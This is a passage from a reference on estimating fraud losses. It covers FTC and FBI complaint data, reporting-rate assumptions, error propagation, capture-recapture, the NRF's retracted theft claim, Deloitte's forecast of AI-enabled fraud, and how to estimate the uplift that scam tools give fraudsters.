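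2. Which other apps or websites did you use to communicate with them before you paid?
3. How much did you pay in total, on what dates and by what method, and how much have you got back?
4. Do you still have the messages, the advertisement, or the person's username or phone number?

With the victim's permission, the survey team could ask the platform to check the username against its records, as banks could with their own cases. Westat hasn't tested these questions, and asking about every service might confuse people trying to remember events from many months ago.

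AI developers have a harder problem because victims don't see the scammer's tools. Even in identity theft, only 21.2% of American victims in 2021 knew how the thief had obtained their information. Asking victims whether AI wrote the messages would mostly measure suspicion. Suppose AI wrote the messages in 60 of 100 scams, and 30 of those victims suspect it, along with 10 of the other 40. The survey's estimate would be 40%. If news stories about AI scams raised the number of suspicious victims in the two groups to 45 and 20 the following year, the estimate would rise to 65%, even though scammers hadn't changed their methods.

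Victims who kept their messages could provide better evidence. If they agreed, the survey team could send distinctive passages to AI developers, who would search their logs for the same text. A match would be strong evidence that the scammer had used that developer's model. Failing to find one would prove little, because the scammer might have edited or translated the text, used another company's model, or written it without AI.

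## Complaint databases and people who do not report

A survey of 10,000 people may find only 15 victims of fraud on a particular network, whereas American agencies receive millions of complaints a year. But most victims never complain, so calculating total losses from these complaints requires an estimate of how much those victims lost.

### What the two American databases contain

The FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network stores reports that people make on the agency's website or by phone, along with reports from nearly 180 other sources. Those sources include the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the postal inspectors and many state attorneys general, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). People can describe the fraud, identify the scammer, and say how contact began, how they paid and how much they lost, but they often leave information out. Only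 about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 gave the consumer's age, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026).

Sentinel received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion of this. Impostor scams produced more than a million reports but only about $3.5 billion in losses. Scammers most often made contact by text message, but victims lost the most money when contact began on social media.

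Businesses and individuals reported losses of about $20.9 billion to the FBI's internet crime complaint centre in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026). This total overlaps with the FTC's, and it includes crimes that ordinary consumers don't experience, such as a criminal posing as a company's supplier and emailing it a false invoice.

According to the FTC, someone other than the victim filed about 16% of the 2024 reports for people aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the whole age group. Relatives may be more likely to step in when the loss is large. An 80-year-old who lives alone and loses the same amount may never appear in the database.

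### The FTC's two totals for 2024

The reporting rate needed here is the share of lost money that appears in the database, so

estimated loss = reported loss / reporting rate

The FTC applied this to 2024 in a report on older consumers. It assumed that Sentinel contained 2.0% of the money lost by people who lost less than $1,000, and 6.7% of the money lost by everyone else:

- Losses under $1,000: $154 million / 0.020 = $7.7 billion
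- Losses of $1,000 or more: $12.6 billion / 0.067 = $188.1 billion

These add up to $195.8 billion. The FTC's published total is $195.9 billion, a difference small enough to come from rounding.

The agency then made a second estimate, in which everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it:

- Losses under $1,000: $154 million / 0.020 = $7.7 billion
- Losses from $1,000 to $10,000: $791 million / 0.067 = $11.8 billion
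- Losses of $10,000 or more: $11.8 billion / 1 = $11.8 billion

This total is $31.3 billion, less than a sixth of the first. The two estimates treat losses below $10,000 in exactly the same way, and those losses come to $19.5 billion in both. The whole gap comes from the reporting rate for larger losses. If *r* is that rate, then

total loss in 2024 = $19.5 billion + $11.8 billion / *r*

| Share of money in losses of $10,000 or more that victims reported (*r*) | Estimated total for 2024 |
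|---|---|
| 3% | $413 billion |
| 6.7% | $196 billion |
| 14% | $104 billion |
| 30% | $59 billion |
| 100% | $31 billion |

People who lost $10,000 or more made up only 13% of those who reported a loss, but they accounted for 93% of the money lost. Nobody has measured how often people with losses this large report them. The FTC acknowledges this and calls its lower figure "very conservative". But in its testimony to Congress in March 2026, it gave only the higher figure, saying that losses "could be as high as $195.9 billion". Losses could be higher still, because nothing rules out a reporting rate below 6.7%.

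In the October 2026 edition of the report, the FTC estimates that Americans aged 60 and over lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, according to Rijo. (Novak (2026) gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*.) The range for 2024 was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, so the higher figure grew from eight times the lower one to nine times. The estimate becomes less certain as large losses make up more of the total. Almazora (2026) reports in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* that losses above $100,000 were only 6% of older adults' loss reports in 2025 but 70% of the money lost.

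### Where the reporting rates come from

The 2.0% and 6.7% come from the nine enforcement cases that Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, matched to complaints. The FTC had the companies' customer records, so it knew how many victims each case had.

| Case | Business | Average loss | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | Undisclosed | $40–$90 | 12,311,307 | 0.35 |
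| Ideal | Payday loan applications | $30–$40 | 2,010,169 | 0.70 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | $90 | 681,124 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer | Computer security | $60 | 304,493 | 3.5 |
| Platinum | Payday loan applications | $110 | 69,576 | 7.3 |
| PHLG | Money transfers for impostor scams | $500 | 2,641 | 109.4 |
| AdvStrategy | Business opportunity | $2,200 | 11,361 | 28.3 |
| Guidance | Business coaching | $1,600–$8,000 | 6,696 | 28.8 |
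| MoneyNow | Business opportunity | $2,800 | 1,801 | 143.8 |

The FTC's rates match the simple averages of these cases. The first six, each with an average loss below $1,000, had a mean of 20.4 complaints per 1,000 victims, or 2.0%. The last three had a mean of 67.0, or 6.7%.

Each average depends heavily on one case. Without PHLG, the rate for small losses would fall from 2.0% to 0.26%, and the FTC's estimate for those losses would rise from $7.7 billion to $60 billion. For losses of $1,000 or more, MoneyNow has a rate of 14%, while AdvStrategy and the third case have rates just below 3%. The FTC's estimate for these larger losses would be about $445 billion using the AdvStrategy rate alone and $88 billion using the MoneyNow rate alone.

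The way the cases were chosen probably makes the rates too high. Raval's statistical analysis required at least 150 complaints about each company, so it excluded frauds that hardly anyone reported, and the FTC finds many of its cases through complaints. The counts also include complaints about unwanted calls, some of which may have come from people who never paid the company.

A second source, Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021), used several FTC surveys. In these, 4.8% of victims said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. This is more than double the 2.0% from the enforcement cases. The survey rate is unaffected by which companies the FTC investigated, but it relies on what people remember and choose to tell an interviewer. It is also of little use for large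 losses, because three-quarters of the victims who gave an amount in the 2017 survey had lost $250 or less.

None of Raval's cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the FTC had to guess whether people who lose that much report more often. They have good reason to, because a report can lead to the payment being stopped. In 2025 the FTC referred 680 reports of high losses to an FBI team that tries to stop payments. The team acted on 200 of them, involving $18.7 million, and banks froze more than $10.8 million, according to Almazora. But someone who has lost their retirement savings to a romance scam may be too ashamed to tell anyone. PHLG's victims also complained about four times as often as AdvStrategy's, although they had lost much less, so the size of the loss isn't the only thing that affects whether people report.

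A fairly small study could narrow the range. Suppose investigators found a random sample of 250 victims who had each lost at least $10,000, and 50 of them, or 20%, had reported it. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. If the same share of the money lost was reported, the total for 2024 would be between $67 billion and $98 billion. Finding the victims without relying on complaints would be hard, but payment companies could do it by contacting random customers who had made large transfers, as the American states did with Western Union's customers.

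### Who complains, and how easily

The reporting rate also varies between communities. Raval compared the postcodes of victims with those of people who complained, controlling for each area's income, age, education and other characteristics. Complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of black residents rises from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. The study compares areas, so it doesn't directly show which individuals complained.

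Raval tested several explanations for why people in these areas complained less, and thinks the most likely is a lower level of trust in other people and institutions generally. If the reason were that people didn't know they had been cheated or where to report it, the gap should have been smaller in cases where victims lost thousands of dollars, but it wasn't. Distrust of government doesn't fit well either, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus showed a similar pattern.

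Differences in how often victims complain can hide much of the harm. Complaints per person are only slightly higher in heavily black areas than in areas with few black residents. After Raval gave more weight to complaints from areas where victims seldom complain, the estimated victimisation rate in heavily black areas was more than three times as high.

A platform that compares complaints about two of its services could wrongly conclude that one has more victims. Suppose each service has 1,000 victims, but 6% of victims complain about the first and 3% about the second. The platform would receive 60 complaints about the first and 30 about the second, and might mistakenly move reviewers from the second to the first.

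Reporting rates can also change over time. Grosz and Raval's *Hassle Costs and Consumer Voice* (2024) studied a redesign that made the FTC's reporting website easier to use. Complaints rose substantially, although the redesign could not have caused more fraud. Suppose a similar change raised reported losses by a quarter, from $10 billion to $12.5 billion, while actual losses stayed the same. Dividing both figures by a reporting rate of 6.7% would wrongly show actual losses rising from $149 billion to $187 billion.

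The redesign also changed who reported. According to the FTC, reports from older people grew the most, and fewer people left out their age. When the agency estimates older adults' losses, it assumes that among people who lost similar amounts, those who leave out their age are as old on average as those who give it. If older people are more likely to leave out their age, their true share of the losses is larger than the FTC's estimate.

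When a platform moves its "report" button, the number of reports can change even if the amount of harm does not. The platform should record the date of every change to its reporting form and, if possible, show the old and new versions to random groups of users for a few weeks. If the new version produces a quarter more reports, the platform can adjust later figures before comparing them with earlier ones.

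### The Consumer Federation's estimate

In March 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimated that Americans lost at least $119 billion to online scams and crimes in 2024. Its July update, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), puts the 2025 figure at $148.2 billion.

The federation seems to have multiplied every FBI figure by about 7.1, which turns $20.9 billion of reported losses into $148 billion, and $11.4 billion of losses involving cryptocurrency into about $81 billion. Multiplying by 7.1 is the same as assuming that victims report 14% of the money they lose. Dividing the FBI's 2024 total of $16.6 billion by 14% gives the federation's original figure of $119 billion.

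That rate is close to the Justice Department's estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. But the share of victims who report can be very different from the share of losses they report. Suppose 90 people lose $500 each and 10 lose $50,000 each, for a total of $545,000. Nine of the first group and five of the second file complaints, so 14% of victims report, but they report $254,500, or 47% of the money. Dividing $254,500 by 14% gives $1.8 million, more than three times the true loss. If people with large losses were the least willing to report, the same method would underestimate the loss.

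Many victims who tell law enforcement about a fraud may also speak only to their local police and never file a complaint with the FBI. If half of the 14% did that, the FBI would hear from only 7% of victims, and the federation's method would give a total twice as large. The 14% rate may be too low for businesses, since a company that has lost millions may have lawyers and insurers who insist on a report. The federation nevertheless includes the FBI's business losses in its average of $1,009 per household.

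Because the federation uses the same multiplier every year, its estimate of growth is just the growth in losses reported to the FBI. Those rose 26%, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion, and the federation's estimate rose by nearly 26%. Some of that increase could come from victims becoming more willing to complain.

The federation's estimate of $119 billion for 2024 is not more reliable than the FTC's two totals just because it lies between them. If the FTC had assumed that victims reported 14% of the money in losses of $10,000 or more, its method would have given $104 billion. The two organisations would then nearly agree because they would have made nearly the same guess about these large losses, which affect the total most.

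### Complaints that mention AI

According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, the FBI linked $893 million of the losses reported in 2025 to AI, including $352 million lost by older adults. The reported scams included calls that imitated the voice of a relative in trouble and investment scams that used deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings).

A complaint can establish that someone lost money and thought AI was involved. How reliable that belief is depends on what the victim saw or heard. A father who gets a call in his daughter's voice and then finds her safe at home has good reason to think someone cloned her voice with AI, though an impersonator on a bad line might also have fooled him. If the victim saved a recording, an expert can examine it. Someone who received only text messages usually can't tell whether a scammer wrote them, a chatbot wrote them, or a scammer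 used a chatbot to translate them.

The FBI's figure therefore probably covers fake voices and videos much better than text. That makes it a poor guide to losses from scams like the one OpenAI described, in which the scammers used ChatGPT mainly to write and translate messages. The figure is about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI, but the true share involving AI could be far larger. Assuming victims were always right when they reported AI, they noticed it in cases worth 43% of the AI-related losses if the true share was 10%, and less than 9% if it was 50%. We can't tell from the FBI's count which share is closer to the truth.

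The Consumer Federation of America applies its usual multiplier to the $893 million and estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion. The estimate accounts for victims who didn't complain, but not for those who complained without realising that the scammer had used AI. The $6.3 billion seems to be part of the national total, although the federation writes that AI "added another $6.3 billion" to it. Applying the same multiplier to the FBI's overall figure already gives $148 billion.

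The complaint form could collect better evidence with a question about what made the victim suspect AI, with separate answers for a familiar person's voice, a video of a famous person, and the wording of messages. Investigators could then check a random sample of complaints of each kind against the victims' recordings and chats. Even then, a complaint would rarely identify the developer, because a victim who correctly recognises that a voice was cloned cannot tell which company's software produced it.

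### The platform's own inbox

Complaints made directly to a platform have a big advantage over those in a public database because a person who reports a scammer from inside an app identifies the exact account. The platform doesn't have to work out which service the scammer used or which account was theirs. It can look up when the scammer first contacted the victim, whom else they contacted and whether the account belongs to a larger network.

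A report button that asks only why the user objects to an account collects no information about losses. The platform could add optional questions about whether the person paid, how much, when and by what method. It should also let people report a conversation long after it has ended or the account has been banned, because victims of investment scams may not realise what happened for months. With the victims' permission, the platform could check the largest amounts against bank statements. The sum of the verified losses, with no multiplier for unreported ones, would give a minimum for the involved loss.

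According to the FTC, Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union forwarded 60,000 complaints to it in 2025, while Apple, LinkedIn and the payment service Zelle link to its website. A link is simpler, but the company may never learn what the victim wrote. A company that collects the complaint itself and forwards a copy can record the amount lost alongside the scammer's account.

An AI developer will receive few complaints from victims, who don't know that its model helped to deceive them. Most of its useful reports will come from the police and other companies, as OpenAI's did from WhatsApp. The developer could ask them for any known losses and for phrases from the scammer's messages to search for in its logs. The reported cases won't be typical, because police and companies are more likely to pass on large or unusual frauds.

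Platforms could also help the FTC measure the reporting rate it is missing. Suppose 250 people tell a social network that they lost at least $10,000, and the FTC finds that 75 of them, or 30%, also reported to Sentinel themselves. The FTC would have to ignore any copies the network had forwarded, or all 250 would appear to have reported. People who complain to a platform are probably more likely than other victims to complain to the government too, so the rate among all victims should be below 30%. If less than 30% of the money they lost was reported as well, the total for 2024 would be at least $59 billion, nearly twice the FTC's lower estimate.

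## Extrapolating from a sample to a total

When the FTC divided reported losses by a reporting rate from nine enforcement cases, it assumed that victims of other frauds complain about as often. A platform makes a similar assumption when it traces some fraudulent accounts to their victims and applies the result to the rest. The usual method is the ratio estimator:

estimated total loss = *X* × (Σ*y* / Σ*x*)

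Here *y* is the loss in each traced case, *x* is something the platform can count in every case, such as accounts or people contacted, and *X* is the platform's total for *x*. Suppose a platform has 10,000 fraudulent accounts, and investigators trace 200 of them to losses of £400,000. The ratio is £2,000 per account, so the estimated total is £20 million. This estimate is correct only if the other 9,800 accounts also took about £2,000 on average. That is a reasonable assumption if the investigators chose the 200 at random, but they often have to trace whichever cases they can get.

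### When the traced cases are unusual

The easiest accounts to trace are those the platform has already caught. Suppose its classifier caught 150 of the 200 within days, and these took an average of £400. The other 50 lasted for months and took an average of £6,800. If an audit shows that 6,000 of the platform's 10,000 fraudulent accounts last for months, the total is £42.4 million, more than double the first estimate.

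Tracing only the largest cases usually has the opposite effect. If the 100 biggest accounts took £50,000 each, multiplying that by all 10,000 accounts gives £500 million. But if the other 9,900 took £500 each, the true total is just under £10 million. Researchers can end up with a sample like this by accident. *Should we trust web-scraped data?* (2023) compared samples of racing games, collected from an online shop in three ways, with the shop's own records, and found that the samples over-represented popular games.

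Ratios also change over time. Hansa was an anonymous online market, mostly for drugs, that Dutch police seized in 2017. Between mid-2016 and mid-2017, its listings grew from 28,700 to 112,800 and its reviews from 20,100 to 233,600, so reviews per listing tripled. Anyone who applied the 2016 ratio to the 2017 listings would have estimated 79,000 reviews, about a third of the true number.

Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022) also used the seized database to test a whole extrapolation in *Measurement by Proxy*. They had copied Hansa's public pages 14 times and, like most researchers in the field, treated each review as one sale. This gave total revenue of $13.1 million, but the database showed about $50.1 million. Their copies contained 51% of the listings, and dividing by that share would have raised the estimate to $25.9 million. This is close to the $27.4 million they calculated from every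 review in the database, even though the listings they missed were typically more expensive and had fewer reviews. Most of the remaining error came from counting each review as one sale, since many buyers never left a review.

A platform can look for such problems by splitting its sample. It can compare the loss per account for accounts caught early and late, large and small accounts, or accounts caught this year and last year, and check how well one half predicts the total for the other. Police data on shoplifting show how much one part of a sample can change the result. Across 24 American cities, reported incidents were 16% higher in the first half of 2023 than in the first half of 2019, but 7% lower when New York City was excluded (D'Innocenzio, 2023, *Retail group forced to correct 'inaccurate' report*).

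Splitting the sample can only show differences among the cases in it. If all 200 accounts are ones the platform caught, no split will measure the losses from uncaught accounts. But if losses rise steadily with the time an account stayed active, the accounts still active have probably caused larger losses than average. The platform should then trace some of the accounts that only its random audit found.

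### How errors multiply

Most estimates need several ratios, each with its own error. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, estimated what banks lost to phishing in a year:

9,347 websites × 30 victims per website × $572 per victim = $160.4 million

Moore and Clayton had confirmed 1,438 sites imitating banks in eight weeks and scaled this up to a year. The estimate of 30 victims came from visitor statistics for just 20 sites, and from 414 forms that visitors had filled in, about half of them with obviously fake details. The $572 figure came from Gartner. They then doubled the total to $320 million, assuming that a gang whose victims they couldn't count stole at least as much as everyone else.

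They called their inputs "rather fuzzy estimates", and small choices change the result. They left out one site with incomplete data that had received more than 500 responses in a day. Adding that day alone would have raised the average from 30 victims to about 40. Gartner estimated losses of $2 billion rather than $160.4 million only because it assumed 3.5 million victims instead of 280,000. Both estimates used the same $572 per victim.

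Suppose an estimate is the product of four factors, each known to within a factor of two. The errors multiply, so it is easiest to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and their squares add. Four errors of one doubling each then combine to √4 = 2 doublings, so the product is known to within a factor of four either way. If all four errors run in the same direction, they combine to four doublings, or a factor of 16. For *n* factors, each known to within a factor of *k*, the product is known to within

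- *k*^√*n* if the errors are independent
- *k*^*n* if they all run together

An estimate of £5 million would therefore range from £1.25 million to £20 million in the first case, and from about £300,000 to £80 million in the second. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about nine.

When a platform estimates several factors from the same sample, the errors tend to be in the same direction. If it estimates both the conversion rate and the average loss from accounts that victims complained about, both will probably be too high. Errors can also offset each other. A loose definition of fraud increases the number of accounts counted as fraudulent but lowers the average loss per account, so the total may hardly change if the platform uses the same definition for both.

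### Finding the factor to measure next

The estimated loss for the messaging service at the start of this reference was £5 million. The service knows how many accounts it has, so four uncertain factors remain. The table shows how the estimate changes when each factor alone takes its lowest or highest plausible value, on the assumption that the factors' errors are independent.

| Factor | Known to within a factor of | Resulting loss | Share of the total uncertainty |
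|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts used for fraud | 1.2 | £4.2 million to £6 million | 1% |
| People reached per fraudulent account | 1.5 | £3.3 million to £7.5 million | 3% |
| Conversion rate | 10 | £0.5 million to £50 million | 89% |
| Average loss per victim | 2 | £2.5 million to £10 million | 8% |

The last column is each factor's squared logarithm divided by the sum of all four, rounded. Together, the errors make the total uncertain by a factor of 11.5 in either direction. If the service measured every factor except the conversion rate perfectly, the range would only narrow to a factor of 10. If it measured the conversion rate to within a factor of three and left the rest alone, the range would narrow to a factor of four. Doubling the number of reviewers who look for fraudulent accounts would therefore waste money that the service should spend on following more of the people those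 accounts contacted.

The £5 million is the middle of the range, and the true loss is equally likely to be above or below it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average of the possible losses is about £11 million, because the range is wide and its high values are much further from the middle than its low ones. A company setting money aside for compensation should use the average.

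### Estimating how many victims are on neither list

A platform and a bank can compare their lists of victims to estimate how many more neither has heard from. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biology. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging and releasing some animals, then checking what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose 400 victims are on a platform's list, 300 are on a bank's, and 60 are on both. The platform's list contains 60 of the bank's 300 victims, or 20%. If it contains 20% of all victims too, there are 400 / 0.20 = 2,000. In general,

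*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. The two companies know of 640 different victims, so they have missed about 1,360. Chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the formula assumes every member of the population is equally likely to be on a list. Fraud victims rarely meet this condition, because people who complain to one company are often more willing to complain to another. The next table has the same two lists and the same overlap, but more than twice as many victims.

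| Victims | True number | On the platform's list | On the bank's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to complain | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Slow to complain | 4,000 | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| All | 4,400 | 400 | 300 | 60 |

The 400 people who are quick to complain supply most of the overlap. This makes both lists look more complete than they are, so the formula gives 2,000 victims instead of 4,400. If the companies could tell the groups apart, they could apply the formula to each and get the right totals, 400 and 4,000. They might separate the groups by size of loss, though that is an imperfect guide to who complains. Neither company can see victims who would never tell anyone.

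Other problems make the estimate too high. If 20 of the 60 people on both lists gave each company a different phone number, the companies would find only 40 matches and estimate 3,000 victims. Official records have similar weaknesses. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* (2017) warns that arrests and hospital admissions are seldom a random sample of a hidden population.

### Capture–recapture for online crime

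In *Fishing for phishes*, Weaver and Collins (2007) applied the method to two lists of phishing sites over 80 days. Because phishers put the same scam at many web addresses, they grouped similar sites into scams instead of counting addresses. They separately counted the blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses that hosted the scams. They estimated that the two lists together covered about 40% of the scams and 80% of the blocks. To estimate the totals, a company would multiply the number of scams on the lists by about 2.5 and the number of blocks by about 1.25.

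*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) uses three lists of Dutch businesses whose files criminals locked for ransom between 2019 and 2022. The lists came from the police, a company that helps victims recover, and websites where criminals publish stolen data. The police list had 48 attacks on large companies and the recovery company's had 11, with 10 on both. The simple formula gives 48 × 11 / 10 ≈ 53 attacks, which is too low because the three lists together already contained 57. Evidently, companies that hired experts also tended to call the police, which increased the overlap and lowered the estimate.

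With a third list, researchers can allow for such links between pairs of lists. Meurs and colleagues estimated 138 attacks on large companies, 219 on medium-sized ones and about 2,700 on small ones, but judged the last figure unreliable. Their estimate of missed attacks on small companies ranged from 751 to 11,978, depending on which links they allowed for. Two standard tests for choosing between models gave different results, and using the model that did best on one of them also doubled the estimate of missed attacks on large and medium-sized companies. When they left out small companies, however, their estimates for the others were almost the same as before.

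They also concluded that their results agreed with an official Dutch survey. That seems generous, given that they put a large company's risk of an attack at 1.3% a year and the survey's average was 3.2%. They appear to have compared a four-year range with the survey's annual rates. The survey may also count attempted attacks and companies that suffered only because a supplier was attacked, which would explain part of the gap.

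A platform can use two detectors as its two lists. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) did this to find questions about Africa or Latin America in a random sample of 2,000 from Polymarket, a betting site. A keyword search found 49 and a classifier based on meaning found 56, with 30 in common. Together they found 75, and the method gives an estimate of about 91 for the true number. The same calculation would be less reliable for fraud detectors, because a scam that looks like an ordinary friendship could easily get past both.

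Cuevas and colleagues tested the simple formula on simulated markets where they knew the true number of listings. Its average error was between 22% and 36%. A more complex method that allows for listings appearing and disappearing had an error of 8% when the researchers collected many pages every two weeks, but 50% when they collected few.

### The retail federation's retraction

In an April 2023 report, the National Retail Federation (NRF), the largest American retail trade group, blamed organised theft for nearly half of the $94.5 billion of stock that shops lost in 2021. These losses, which retailers call shrink, include shoplifting, theft by employees and errors in handling stock. In December 2023 the NRF withdrew the claim after the trade publication Retail Dive found mistakes in the data.

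Nobody had measured the share. D'Innocenzio reports that an analyst at K2, the firm that worked on the report with NRF, took a figure of $45 billion from 2021 Senate testimony and linked it to the $94.5 billion from NRF's survey. The witness, Ben Dugan, had cited a coalition of retailers and police that he led. NRF could not establish where the coalition got the number, but a 2016 NRF survey had put *all* shrink at $45 billion. If that was the source, the "half" was one year's total shrink divided by a later year's.

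NRF's own data could have exposed the error. All external theft accounted for 36% of shrink in its survey for 2022, according to Retail Dive, a share that had been steady for years. That would be about $34 billion of the $94.5 billion, so organised theft alone couldn't have reached $45 billion. Portside's *Retail Group Retracts Startling Claim About 'Organized' Shoplifting* reports that experts put organised theft closer to 5% of shrink, or under $5 billion. Even that figure is uncertain, because retailers often can't tell why stock has disappeared.

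NRF called the mistaken text "purely incidental to the findings" and deleted it without offering another dollar estimate. In 2024 it stopped publishing its survey of shrink, after 32 editions. Its newer reports instead give changes in the number of incidents, such as an 18% rise in shoplifting in 2024, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailers Report Sharp Rise in Theft and Violence, New NRF Study Finds* (2025). That figure comes from 70 companies that account for a quarter of American retail sales, and NRF states that 63% of them have more than 10,000 employees. Applying their results to small shops would mean extrapolating mostly from very large companies.

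### Deloitte's $40 billion forecast

In 2024 the accounting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its staff scored each of the 26 kinds of fraud in the FBI's complaint data on how much generative AI might affect it. They then assumed a growth rate for each kind under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios of AI adoption, drawing on past trends and their colleagues' judgement. Deloitte's description of the method doesn't give the scores or the growth rates.

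The $40 billion is probably the aggressive scenario, because The Daily Hodl (2024) reports a base case of $30 billion. Deloitte's arithmetic is also slightly off, because its stated growth rate of 32% a year would turn $12.3 billion into $37 billion after four years.

The starting figure of $12.3 billion can't be losses from AI-enabled fraud, since it exceeds the $10.55 billion that the FBI estimated for all scam complaints in 2023. It seems to cover nearly all the losses victims reported to the FBI's internet crime centre, whether or not AI was involved. The forecast is therefore best read as a prediction of total reported losses in a world where criminals use AI.

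On that reading, the forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Growth of 32% a year implies losses of $16.2 billion in 2024 and $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI's totals were $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. Losses grew 26% in 2025. They would have to grow 38% in each of the next two years to reach $40 billion in 2027, but only 20% a year to reach $30 billion. However, Deloitte never specified which FBI total to use. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives a figure of $17.7 billion for online fraud alone, which would put losses well behind the forecast.

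None of this tests whether AI is causing the growth. The FBI's count of AI-linked losses can't settle the question because, according to Shadow AI Watch, it relies on complainants' statements and keywords. Deloitte's forecast would look equally accurate whether reported losses reached $40 billion because of AI, a cryptocurrency boom or victims' greater willingness to complain.

Later accounts have changed what the number means. Quartz described it as American *banking* losses from fraud. In August 2026 the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan made it a worldwide figure in *40 مليار دولار خسائر الاحتيال المدعوم بالذكاء الاصطناعي عالمياً 2027* (2026). A month later, Inversor Latam's *Las pérdidas por fraude habilitado por GenAI aumentarían a US$40.000 millones* (2026) presented it as losses from AI-enabled fraud.

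A later Deloitte forecast is easier to check. It covers authorised push payment fraud in the United States and uses 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories. In the baseline scenario, losses rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year.

### Reporting an extrapolated total

A platform that publishes an extrapolated loss should give a range and explain what the range includes. A sampling margin of error covers only chance, so the platform should widen it, or publish a second range, to allow for ratios that may not hold outside the sample. For each ratio, it should state who was measured, when, how investigators found them, and why the result should apply to everyone else. It should also check the total against any larger quantity that contains it, as NRF could have done with external theft.

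The number and the scenario belong in the sentence that defines the loss, because readers may repeat only that sentence. Deloitte's headline figure would have been harder to misread if it had been worded "up to $40 billion in total reported US fraud losses in 2027 under aggressive AI adoption", assuming that is what Deloitte meant.

A sensitivity table, like the one for the messaging service, shows readers how much each factor matters. When one factor that nobody has measured dominates, the platform should not publish a single headline number. It can give a separate result for each plausible value of that factor instead. For the messaging service, the table would be:

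| If the conversion rate is | The loss is about | Range from the other factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | £0.5 million | £0.2 million to £1.1 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | £5 million | £2.2 million to £11 million |
| 1 in 200 | £50 million | £22 million to £114 million |

The middle row is no more reliable than the others unless someone has evidence for that conversion rate. If the service has to give one figure, it can publish the losses it has traced and verified, and label them as a minimum.

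## Estimating what would have happened without the platform

An extrapolated total is an involved loss, so it includes money that fraudsters would have taken anyway. To estimate the caused loss from this total, a platform needs the ratio, *R*, of what fraudsters took with its service to what the same fraudsters would have taken without it. *R* measures uplift, which is how much more a fraudster achieves with a tool than without it.

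### The caused share

If fraudsters took *L* with the tool, they would have taken *L*/*R* without it. The difference is the caused loss, so

caused share of the involved loss = (*L* − *L*/*R*) / *L* = (*R* − 1) / *R*

At *R* = 1.5, the caused share is one third, because a fraudster who took $150,000 would have taken $100,000 without the platform. At *R* = 4.5, it is 78%. Doubling *R* to 9 raises the share only to 89%, so errors in *R* matter most when *R* is small.

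*R* has to be the ratio of fraudsters' total takings with the tool to their total takings without it. Suppose half the involved loss comes from fraudsters whom the tool didn't help (*R* = 1) and half from fraudsters whose takings it quadrupled (*R* = 4). The tool caused none of the first half and 75% of the second, or 37.5% of the total. Averaging the two ratios gives 2.5, which would put the share caused by the tool at 60%, well above the correct figure. If some fraudsters would never have started without the tool, everything they took counts as caused by it.

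To find the tool's share of *all* fraud losses, a platform also needs the fraction of fraudsters who use it, *f*. If users and non-users would have taken the same amount on average without the tool, then

caused share of all fraud losses = *f*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *f*(*R* − 1))

When half of fraudsters use a tool with an *R* of 1.5, the formula gives 20%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how much of a disease is due to smoking. A platform that knows what share of all losses involved the tool can get the same result by multiplying that share by (*R* − 1)/*R*. In this example, the tool was involved in 60% of losses, and a third of 60% is 20%.

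Both versions assume that fraudsters don't compete for victims. If a scammer with a chatbot takes the savings of someone who would otherwise have lost them to another scammer, the first scammer's takings rise but total losses don't.

### Efficiency gains and uplift

A tool can raise a fraudster's takings by increasing the number of people reached, the share of them who lose money or the average loss per victim. *R* is the product of the factors by which these three quantities change. If a chatbot lets each scam worker handle 50% more conversations and changes nothing else, *R* is 1.5.

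OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) concludes that every scam network the company had banned that year used AI mainly "as a scaling and efficiency tool", for tasks such as translation and writing messages. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in the cases it disrupted, according to Scripps News' *‘Evolution, not revolution’*.

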